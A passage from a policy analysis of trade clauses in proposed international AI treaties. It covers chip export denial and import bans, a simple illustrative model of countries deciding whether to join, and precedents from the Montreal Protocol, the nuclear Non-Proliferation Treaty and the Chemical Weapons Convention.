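The United States already restricts imports based on where their software comes from. Its connected-vehicle rule bars Chinese and Russian software that connects a vehicle to outside networks or drives it automatically. The software restrictions took effect on 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). Restrictions on connectivity hardware will follow for model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

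The rule relies on declarations from companies and does not expect customs officers to examine code. The manufacturer or importer must submit a declaration to the Commerce Department at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. It must certify that nobody with a relevant link to China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software, and that it has investigated its supply chain. It must also keep the supporting documents in case officials ask for them. A company that wants an exception must describe the software and its plan to reduce the risk, and the department aims to decide within 90 days.

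This is close to a ban on goods that embody AI, but it covers only one kind of product and two countries. There are few carmakers, they already deal with regulators, and they release new car models yearly. An online AI service may change its underlying model every few weeks, so a 60-day notice period would be much more disruptive.

The rule also uses a different test of origin. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that a manufacturer with sufficient links to China or Russia cannot sell new cars containing the restricted technology in the United States, even if it builds them there. The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, covers suppliers "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" either country. A Chinese-owned lab that trained its model in a certified state would fail this test but could pass Trager and colleagues' test. Ownership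 is usually easier to establish than the location of a training run, but it is weaker evidence of whether a competent regulator supervised the training.

The rule's exemption for older software would be useful for open-weight models. It covers components made before 17 March 2026 unless a Chinese or Russian entity maintains or alters them afterwards. Under a similar exemption, the insurance company could keep a model it had downloaded before the ban but could not install the foreign lab's next version.

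The rule also exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. This exemption would not cover the insurance company if it kept its changes private. Even an unmodified open-weight model might not qualify, because the exemption depends on human-readable source code, and a model's parameters are not readable in that sense.

The regulation applies to the people and companies that develop the software. An American programmer who uses a Chinese coding assistant is probably still the developer, so even this fairly strict rule seems not to cover goods developed with AI.

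### Government bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers a chatbot app and publishes open-weight models. Most government bans on its products have covered only the government's own equipment. In February 2025, for example, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. A few days earlier, Italy's privacy regulator had gone further and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

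Such bans need almost no proof of origin, since they name the company and an IT department can block its app and web address. They are less effective against copies, because anyone can host DeepSeek's open-weight models on a domestic server under another name, and customers might never find out.

The United States has considered broader measures. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the administration reportedly revived the idea of banning Chinese AI models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban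 nearly impossible to enforce. Officials were also considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

By October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the list. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) described a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Under a certification scheme, an international body would decide which countries failed the standard, so governments would have less room to bargain over that decision. They could still enforce their own import laws weakly when relations with an uncertified country mattered more.

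A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Officials would probably need some kind of inventory before any ban on open-weight models, because they would have to find the software to enforce the ban.

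Delay also makes a ban more expensive. The chairmen's foreword compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

### The EU AI Act

Scholefield and colleagues compare the certification scheme to the EU AI Act because the Act keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. But the Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and compliance depends on the product and its provider, not on the regulator in the provider's country. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the X-ray software could come from any country if its maker completed the required assessment, and a European company that had not done so could not sell its own version.

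For high-risk systems, the maker must assess the system and prepare technical documentation, and the importer must check that the maker has done both. The Act also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output, so a company cannot avoid the rules by keeping its servers abroad. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which become stricter above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold in Trager and colleagues' example.

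The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). So no one yet knows from experience whether importers can carry out these checks well.

The Act treats careful companies in badly regulated countries better than a certification scheme would. It also handles the insurance program fairly simply, because the company that sells the program is responsible for it and its legality doesn't depend on where the original model came from. The disadvantage is that European officials rely heavily on the developer's documents and on tests of the finished product. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may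 not detect. A foreign regulator with access to the training could help, if others had good reason to trust it.

### A version that officials could enforce

The most workable ban would cover commercial AI products and services, and a short list of machines that already need approval before sale, such as cars and medical devices. The seller would name the model its product was built on, give the model's licence number and sign a declaration, as carmakers now do in the United States. The ban would have to cover domestic sales as well as imports, or it would miss products like the insurance program. It would also need to apply only to models above a minimum size and exempt products already in use.

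Officials could not realistically enforce a ban on all goods developed with AI. They would have to let in a water pump developed with AI, for example, and they would miss most distilled models and most private use of open-weight models.

These gaps matter for MIRI's argument about unfair competition. The workable ban would stop a foreign company from selling a cheap, poorly supervised chatbot in member states, but a pump manufacturer in one of those states could still run a free foreign model on its own computers and undercut a local rival that paid for a licensed one.

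## How do these clauses change a country's choice to stay out?

Export denial and import bans both make a country worse off if it stays outside an AI treaty. Whether that is enough to make it join depends on what it would give up by joining and how much of its trade the members control. Most of the theory comes from economists who study environmental treaties, where countries are similarly tempted to leave the work to others.

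### Free-riding

If a treaty made a disaster caused by AI less likely, the country that ordered 20,000 chips would be safer whether or not it joined. By staying out, it would also avoid paying for a regulator and inspections. Economists call this free-riding.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, shows how large the effect can be for carbon emissions. A government that considers only its own country's interests counts only the damage that falls at home. If countries differ only in size, each one acting alone would set this price on emissions:

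carbon price = country's share of world output × worldwide damage from one more ton

If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with 4% of world output would charge its polluters $1. The average price across countries of realistic sizes is about 12% of the efficient level.

Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. Two countries that reach an agreement each count the damage to the other, so they charge more. But every new member raises the price all members must charge, which increases what a member can save by leaving. In Nordhaus's analysis of identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

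AI fits Nordhaus's model imperfectly. In the model, damage rises in proportion to emissions, so one small country that stays out does little harm. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a single reckless AI project could cause a catastrophe. If so, a country able to build frontier AI cannot simply leave safety to others. Countries with no prospect of building it are the purest free-riders, and their absence matters least for safety, though that could change if they acquire chips.

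### Threats that governments would carry out

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that environmental treaties need a means of enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and still require large cuts in emissions. Progress on one of these goals often comes at the expense of another. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan ratified it only after other countries agreed to weaken its terms.

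Trade restrictions could deter countries from staying out, but Barrett warns that they would have to be severe and credible, and that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. The European Union made a credible threat in a dispute over steel. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. The United States dropped its steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

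Kyoto's members had a weaker threat. They could suspend a cheating country's right to trade emission permits, but this would change the price of permits and hurt some countries that had complied. Barrett thinks they would not have suspended trading rights in some important cases.

Barrett also points out that any penalty on outsiders must apply equally to members that break the rules. Otherwise a country could escape the penalty by joining and then carry on as before. A certification scheme could penalize such a member by withdrawing its certificate.

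### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested whether a modest penalty could overcome free-riding. Members of his proposed "climate club" would keep their carbon prices at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modeled the world as 15 regions, each of which joins only if membership makes it better off, and looked for a club that no set of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

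A uniform tariff requires customs officers to know only which country a product came from, not how it was made. However, it would penalise many companies that have nothing to do with AI. The MIRI team would allow general trade sanctions on chip-rich countries that refuse to join, but none of the main AI proposals includes a standing tariff of this kind.

In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

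Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

The $100 club does badly because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff stays the same. Once some regions stay out, the tariff also covers less of each outsider's trade, so staying out hurts less. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50.

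A strict AI treaty could fail in the same way. Countries with AI ambitions would give up more under MIRI's training ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP than under a ceiling a thousand times higher, so fewer of them would probably join to avoid the same trade penalty.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and presents the results as an extended example, not a proposal for a specific treaty. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a threat to embargo free-riders, which is closer to chip denial than a small tariff is. They found that the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed. In some cases the embargo would have held a global agreement together, but the threat to impose it was not credible.

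### A simple model of joining

The model below applies similar reasoning to AI. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A country joins when:

s × T > c + G

T is the value to the country of all the trade that the clauses could affect, such as its chip imports and its sales of AI products abroad. Members account for a share s of that trade, so the country loses s × T by staying out. The cost of complying with the treaty is c, and G is what the country hopes to gain by developing AI unrestrained. The treaty's safety benefits do not appear because the country gets them whether or not it joins.

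A country that imports all its AI chips and has no plans to build frontier models might have T = 10, c = 1 and G = 0. It would join once 10s exceeded 1, meaning that members accounted for more than a tenth of its trade. A rival with its own chip industry depends less on imports and has more to gain from staying out. With T = 6, c = 4 and G = 5, it would join only if 6s exceeded 9. This would require s to be above 1.5, which is impossible because members cannot account for more than all of its trade.

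In general, a country joins once s exceeds (c + G) ÷ T. Each country that joins raises s for those still outside. The next table adds three countries that fall between the importer and the rival and, for simplicity, assumes that s is the same for every country.

| Country | T | c | G | Joins when s exceeds | Share of trade it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
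| Country A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Country B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Country C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rival | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1.50 | Never joins |

If the founding members account for 30% of trade, the importer joins and raises the total to 35%. That is enough for Country A to join. Its trade brings in Country B, and then Country C joins, so the members end up with 65% of trade. If the founders account for only 20%, the importer raises the total to 25% and nobody else joins.

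The tipping point is 25%, because the founders' share plus the importer's 5% must exceed the 30% that Country A requires. A founding group with 26% of trade would grow to 61%, while one with 24% would stop at 29%.

Early members therefore matter most, because each one increases the penalty for staying out for every country that has yet to decide. Country C joins last, so its membership doesn't affect any other country's decision. The founders need some other reason to act, such as fear of an uncontrolled AI race, because at the start there are no members to impose penalties.

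The MIRI team notes that joining early may also cost more, because members have to monitor the countries outside, and at first there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. The team expects this to put off smaller countries in particular, and suggests that founders such as the United States and China do much of the monitoring early on.

### Which trade counts

The model's s should include only trade that the country cannot replace. If another non-party could supply all the chips the country wanted, the members' refusal to sell would do little harm, even if they had previously supplied 90% of its chips. If members control a stage of production that nobody else can perform, s for chips could be close to 1 from the start.

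Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on the second possibility. So few governments control the chip supply chain that export denial might already be well past the tipping point when it begins. A few governments could not achieve the same with an import ban, because an outsider can sell its AI products in any market that remains open.

Chip denial can also reduce G, since a country that cannot get chips has less to gain from developing AI unrestrained. Suppose an ambitious country has the same numbers as the rival but no chip industry, and its gains shrink in proportion to the chips that members withhold. It would join when 6s > 4 + 5(1 − s), or when s exceeds about 0.82, which is high but no longer impossible.

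### Making enforcement the default

Even after joining, a country has a reason to let other members do the enforcing. If it quietly keeps trading with an outsider, it profits from that trade while the others keep up most of the pressure. This is another form of free-riding, and if enough members do it, s falls.

Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a transition period, a state could be certified only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified states. Sanctions are usually difficult because governments have to find the political will to impose them. Under this rule, the restrictions would already be in each country's law, so governments would need political will to remove them instead. A government that repealed its restrictions alone would risk its own access to other members' markets. To stop enforcing without that risk, members would have to change the international rules together.

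According to Trager and colleagues, a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation. They concede that the requirement would make the agreement harder to launch than if states were only asked to adopt trade restrictions.

Scholefield and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which they say found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This only partly supports including trade clauses in an AI treaty, because trade treaties offer members commercial benefits directly, whereas an AI treaty would use trade to enforce safety rules that some members might not otherwise want.

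Trager and colleagues warn of a weakness in the enforcement condition. If a key state left, others could follow until the agreement reverted to the weaker version or collapsed. They think the loss of a few key markets might be enough to cause this.

Suppose the founders in the illustration start with 30% of trade, membership grows to 65%, and then a founder with 15% leaves. The other members then account for only 40% of Country C's possible trade. Country C requires 50%, so it leaves too. Country B leaves next, because the other members account for 30% of its possible trade and it requires 40%. Country A then leaves because its figure has fallen to 20% and it requires 30%. Only the remaining founders and the importer stay, with 20% of trade between them.

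Real countries would probably leave more slowly, because they would already have paid to set up a regulator and leaving would save only its running costs. But the enforcement condition could add to the pressure to leave. If the United States left and lost its certification, every remaining member would have to ban products built on American models or lose its own certification. Many governments would probably prefer to drop the condition.

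### Would members accept their own losses?

The model includes only an outsider's losses, but the members that impose the penalty also lose trade. Nordhaus's tariff avoids this problem because a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it by lowering the price that foreign sellers receive. In the US example, tariffs on the remaining outsiders account for $36.7 billion a year of the benefit of joining.

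Export denial has the opposite effect. A member that refused the order for 20,000 chips would give up around $625 million in sales and collect nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that overly strict US chip controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets and could jeopardise the country's lead in AI. The United States and Taiwan would lose most of the sales, while a member that makes no chips could support the policy at almost no cost.

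An import ban is easier for members to accept than chip export denial, because their own AI companies gain customers. But hospitals and other buyers in member countries would face higher prices or a narrower choice of software.

Belfield replies that chipmaking countries would have their own reasons to refuse to sell to countries that stay out, because they would not want to supply a compute haven that could endanger them and undercut their companies. This is convincing when the buyer looks dangerous, but less so when the buyer is a harmless importer, whose purchases threaten nobody unless it resells the chips. Members may therefore be least willing to deny chips to harmless importers, even though these countries should be the easiest to recruit by threatening to do so.

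### Would joining bring access?

A threat to withhold trade works only if joining restores the trade. The certification scheme does not guarantee this, since Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips.

The model can include this doubt by multiplying s × T by p, the probability that joining brings access. If p is one half, every threshold doubles. The importer then needs 20% of trade to be with members, Country A needs 60% and Country B 80%. Country C would never join, since it would need more than 100%. The founders would need over 55% of trade to bring in Country A, compared with 25% before.

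The Biden administration's diffusion rule on AI chips placed countries in tiers, and the Carnegie Endowment argued that the rule's replacement should treat major partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably. A friendly country could reasonably worry that it would again be placed in the wrong tier, even after meeting an international standard.

MIRI's draft makes a firmer promise on chips, though not on chipmaking equipment, because it includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties. If Anyone Builds It's commentary on the related treaty explains that chips typically last only a few years, so selling them to a member that might later leave carries limited risk. A country that wanted only chips would therefore have good reason to trust the offer.

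### Would outsiders put trade first?

Treaty members could withhold technology that other countries want. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the growing demand for American chips, data centres and frontier models as a possible source of influence over "swing states", which have not firmly aligned with one side. But depending on this technology can also make a government want other suppliers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that even traditional US partners were increasingly worried about relying on American technology, which could increase demand for computing from elsewhere.

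A country that values its independence has a higher cost of joining, c. If the importer would pay 4 to avoid foreign supervision of its AI sector, its total cost rises from 1 to 5, and it joins only when members account for at least half of its trade. Belfield acknowledges that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their access.

Outsiders would probably be more resentful if they had no say in the rules. Barrett argues that blunt trade restrictions used to enforce an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might provoke a trade war. Excluded countries could also form their own trading club, which would lower costs for all of them.

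The MIRI team expect AI companies in countries outside the agreement to lobby against joining, because they would keep the profits from risky development while everyone shared the danger. This lobbying might lead a government to act on a higher G than the country as a whole would choose.

### Inducements

Supporters of these treaties propose benefits as well as penalties. The MIRI team would give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and have richer members provide technical help and share costs with poorer ones. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology, including with developing countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes the idea from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech on nuclear technology. In an interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe described a package of safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation.

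In the model, a country offered benefits worth b joins if s × T + b > c + G. If the importer and Countries A, B and C each receive benefits worth 1, the tipping point falls from 25% of trade to 15%. The founders would have to provide benefits worth 4 in total, but they could start with a much smaller coalition. Benefits also ease doubts about access, because members can deliver some of them early.

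Nordhaus is wary of payments between members, because countries can keep proposing new ways to divide the money. If three countries share 300 equally and a majority decides, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a new majority can overturn that deal just as easily. Very poor countries are the exception, since Nordhaus would not expect them to make the same commitments as rich ones. Barrett is more favourable to payments and cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which combined trade restrictions with a fund for developing countries. Eichner and Pethig found cases in which payments within the coalition made an embargo threat credible again.

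Fixed services, such as a set amount of computing time for each small member, might cause fewer disputes than a shared fund that members could divide again each year.

Another option is to ask less of some countries. Iverson (2024) extended Nordhaus's model to a club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and the club achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions. An AI treaty could similarly let countries with few chips track their hardware without setting up a full regulator for frontier models. If this reduced Country A's c from 2 to 1, Country A would join when members had 20% of trade instead of 30%.

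### What could bring in a rival

If members account for 65% of trade, the rival would lose 3.9 by staying out and 9 by joining. To persuade it to join, members would need to offer benefits worth more than 5.1, nearly as much as all the trade that the clauses could affect.

The rival might still join if it came to expect less gain from unrestrained development. At the same level of membership, its G would have to fall from 5 to below −0.1, meaning it would expect unrestrained development to leave it slightly worse off. A government could reach that conclusion if it thought a race would probably end in disaster.

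*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this choice for two competing powers and finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could prefer a treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. If the stronger state still refused equal terms, the weaker one could offer concessions. Finke likewise expects the incentives to sign to depend heavily on the gap between the leading countries, and assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China.

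Monitoring costs limit what such a deal can include. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country accepts an agreement only if cooperating is better for it than racing, even after paying for monitoring. In one worked example, the countries would pay for at most enough monitoring to catch a cheat about once every 18 months on average. They would not agree if catching cheats in time required closer monitoring.

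These results matter most for proposals that might leave China outside. The Secure Chips Agreement would offer China renewed access to advanced chips, but in the illustration the rival gains only 6 from full access to trade and loses 9 by joining. The offer of chips would probably not be enough unless China's government also came to see the race itself as a danger.

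## What happened when earlier treaties restricted trade with non-parties?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for the AI proposals. Its members stopped trading those chemicals with non-members, and every UN member eventually joined. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have similar clauses and nearly universal membership. But several of the few countries that stayed out wanted the weapons, and the trade restrictions did not always stop them.

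### What the Montreal Protocol restricted

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* contains the Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with non-parties. The original 1987 wording required members to stop importing CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, which meant by January 1990.

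The original export ban, due to start in 1993, bound only developing countries with low consumption. Richer members faced an accounting penalty instead. The treaty capped each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. A member that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would count all 100 as consumption, not 80. UNEP's amended *Article 4* extends the export ban to every member.

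The treaty also covered goods containing the chemicals. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members drew up a list of these goods that included refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected had a year to stop importing the goods from non-parties. Members never made similar lists for chemicals added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any new product ban could start.

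Article 4 also required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics and flash-frozen food. A panel of experts examined the idea in 1993. It found that laboratories could sometimes detect traces of the chemicals, at great expense, but that CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace. The cost of testing so many products would have greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the members agreed that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly.

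A ban on goods developed with AI would face the same difficulty, because inspecting a water pump wouldn't reveal whether an AI model was used to design it, just as inspecting a circuit board doesn't reveal whether CFCs were used to clean it. Experience with the Montreal Protocol therefore supports keeping an import ban narrow.

### Did the bans bring countries in?

By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The OECD counted 24 countries that had not joined, which together had about 120 million people and included no significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

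South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, provides the best evidence that the trade bans helped. Its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. The government also expected switching to other chemicals to cost more than any foreign aid it would receive. But Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

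Much of that threat came from a possible ban on goods made with CFCs, but members abandoned the ban the following year. Korea therefore seems to have responded partly to a measure that turned out to be unworkable. An AI treaty could in principle benefit from similar uncertainty about whether its restrictions would work, but a government that knew the Montreal history would have less reason to believe the threat.

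China and India said they would join only if richer countries paid enough towards the cost of switching. In 1990 members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million to cover the entry of China and India. Two further rounds added $1.05 billion for 1994–99. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The timing suggests that the trade clauses were not enough on their own. They had been in the text since 1987, yet very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before members agreed on the fund, although the first import ban started only in January 1990 and most governments had felt little effect from it by then. According to the OECD, the fund brought in India and China, which left the market outside the treaty so small that the trade restrictions made joining attractive to almost everyone else. This is the tipping process described in the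 previous section, started in this case by payments.

Falling costs also made membership easier. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. In 1989 it expected products and methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFCs by 2000, and in 1993 it raised that estimate to 49%. Some of these alternatives cost less than the CFCs they replaced. Public concern about the hole in the ozone layer grew over the same period. Developing countries also received ten extra years to meet each target.

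All these changes happened together, so the order in which countries joined cannot show how much each change mattered. Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016) illustrates the difficulty with a model in which membership becomes more valuable over time and each government's choice can speed up or delay the others'. A rush of new members could occur because staying out had become more costly or because joining had become cheaper. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the causes. Its cautious conclusion that trade restrictions and aid together created a strong reason to join seems right.

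### What membership achieved

Joining did not mean cutting consumption straight away. The table shows the OECD's figures for CFCs and halons, in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

| Country or region | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | About zero |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 |
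| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 |

The countries that the trade clauses and the fund helped to attract used more of the chemicals in 1994 than in 1986. World production and consumption of CFCs still fell by more than 80% within a decade because rich countries cut theirs so much, as Dugoua (2021) reports. An AI treaty could give a new member extra time to set up a regulator, but allowing it ten years to stop dangerous training runs would be unsafe if, as MIRI's researchers argue, one reckless project could cause a catastrophe.

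The bans also helped stop production from moving abroad. The OECD found very few cases of companies relocating to escape the treaty. A manufacturer that moved to a non-party could not sell the chemicals back to members, and after a few years hardly any non-parties were left. This is good evidence that trade clauses can prevent compute havens, at least once membership is wide.

Members treated each other much more gently than they treated outsiders. When Russia, a large producer, missed its targets in 1996, the other members recommended financial help. In 1997 they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system. They did agree that a member still making a chemical after its deadline could not export recycled supplies of it. This leniency could have let a country join to avoid the penalty and then ignore the rules, as Barrett warned. Aid reduced this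 problem because Russia's difficulties were largely economic.

Smugglers exploited the Montreal Protocol's different deadlines for different countries. By 1997 they were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, often by labelling new chemicals as recycled or hiding them among legal shipments to developing countries. Universal membership would not have prevented this, because the smuggling depended on some members still being allowed to make chemicals that others had banned.

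### Non-parties that followed the rules

Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol lets a country avoid the trade bans without joining. The members' annual meeting must find that the country fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and the country must submit data to support that finding. In 1987 this exemption covered only imports from the complying country, but an amendment extended it to exports.

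UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from the trade restrictions between 1 January 1993 and the date its membership took effect. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* offered other non-parties a temporary exemption from the export bans if they declared their compliance and sent in data by 31 March 1993. Members would make a final decision on those exemptions at their next meeting.

The rule became useful again as members amended the treaty, because a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later exemptions for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and for a group that included Kenya and Ecuador. These countries belonged to the Protocol but had not yet ratified its Beijing Amendment. Without the exemptions, parliamentary delays could have led to trade bans between countries that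 were all following the same rules.

MIRI's draft would make chip sales depend on whether a country has joined. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's Article 4(8) would let the technical body approve sales to a country that obeyed the limits but could not or would not sign. This could solve much of the problem with Taiwan, although China might object to wording that called Taiwan a state. It would also make it easier to argue under trade law that the restrictions serve safety and do not simply punish non-members.

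Proving compliance with an AI treaty would be harder than it was for Colombia, which could report how many tonnes of each chemical it had made, imported and exported. A non-party to an AI treaty would have to show that it had no hidden data centres and had carried out no forbidden training runs, which would require inspections. A country that accepted those inspections would already have taken on most of the burden of membership.

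### Nuclear exports

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bans them for all other members. Under Article III(2), the model for Belfield's proposal, members may supply nuclear material and equipment to any country other than those five only if international safeguards apply. These safeguards are inspections and accounting checks meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted material to a bomb.

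Under this condition, a non-party could buy a reactor, admit inspectors to it and keep an uninspected one elsewhere. In 1992, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, ended this by agreeing to sell the most sensitive items only to countries that placed all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has not officially confirmed its arsenal. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the 1950s. Israel got its main reactor from France, also before the NPT existed. India's test led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened export rules after both countries already had their reactors.

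Pakistan developed nuclear weapons while export controls were in place. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan then bought many parts from European companies. Some of the parts were too ordinary to appear on the control lists. North Korea, by contrast, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

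Other countries gave up their weapons programmes and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. All three had recently undergone major political changes, including the end of military rule in Argentina and Brazil, so export controls alone cannot explain their decisions. The controls probably made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, which left more time for political change.

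In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule it had adopted in 1992. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and to follow the group's export rules. It kept its weapons, left its military reactors uninspected and did not join the NPT. The United States, which wanted closer relations with India, had pressed for the exemption. Several smaller members objected and could have blocked it, since the group decides by consensus, but they eventually gave way.

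Supporters argued that inspections of some Indian reactors were better than none, and that India had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that other countries would learn that they could outlast a ban. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan. It said they were part of an arrangement made before it joined the group in 2004, but other members disputed this.

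Colombia had to meet the same limits as members to get its exemption, while India received terms written for it alone, which no NPT member without recognised weapons could have had. A large country that stayed out of an AI treaty might expect terms like India's if it was an attractive market or a useful ally. That expectation would weaken export denial from the start, because the country would weigh joining against holding out for a better offer, rather than against permanent exclusion. A rule like Article 4(8) could help by fixing the terms in advance, if members refused to negotiate others.

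### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause that comes closer to a complete ban on trade with non-parties. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and commercial use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. From 29 April 2000, three years after the convention entered into force, members could not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or buy from them. Until then, exporters needed a certificate from the buyer's government promising peaceful use.

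Members have never agreed to extend the ban to the more common chemicals in Schedule 3, which they can still sell to non-parties with such a certificate. MIRI's draft makes a similar distinction between AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell, and other advanced chips, which they could sell with permission.

The approaching cut-off influenced the United States, where chemical companies feared losing export markets if the country stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade association urged the Senate to approve the convention, and it did so in April 1997, just before the convention took effect. This suggests that AI companies might lobby for joining a treaty if they sell mainly to member countries, whereas MIRI's researchers expect them to lobby against it. But the chemical companies gave up almost nothing, because they had little interest in making weapons.

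The convention now has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Syria stayed out until 2013, thirteen years after the trade ban began. It joined because the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. International investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again after the country joined.

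### Hazardous waste and wildlife

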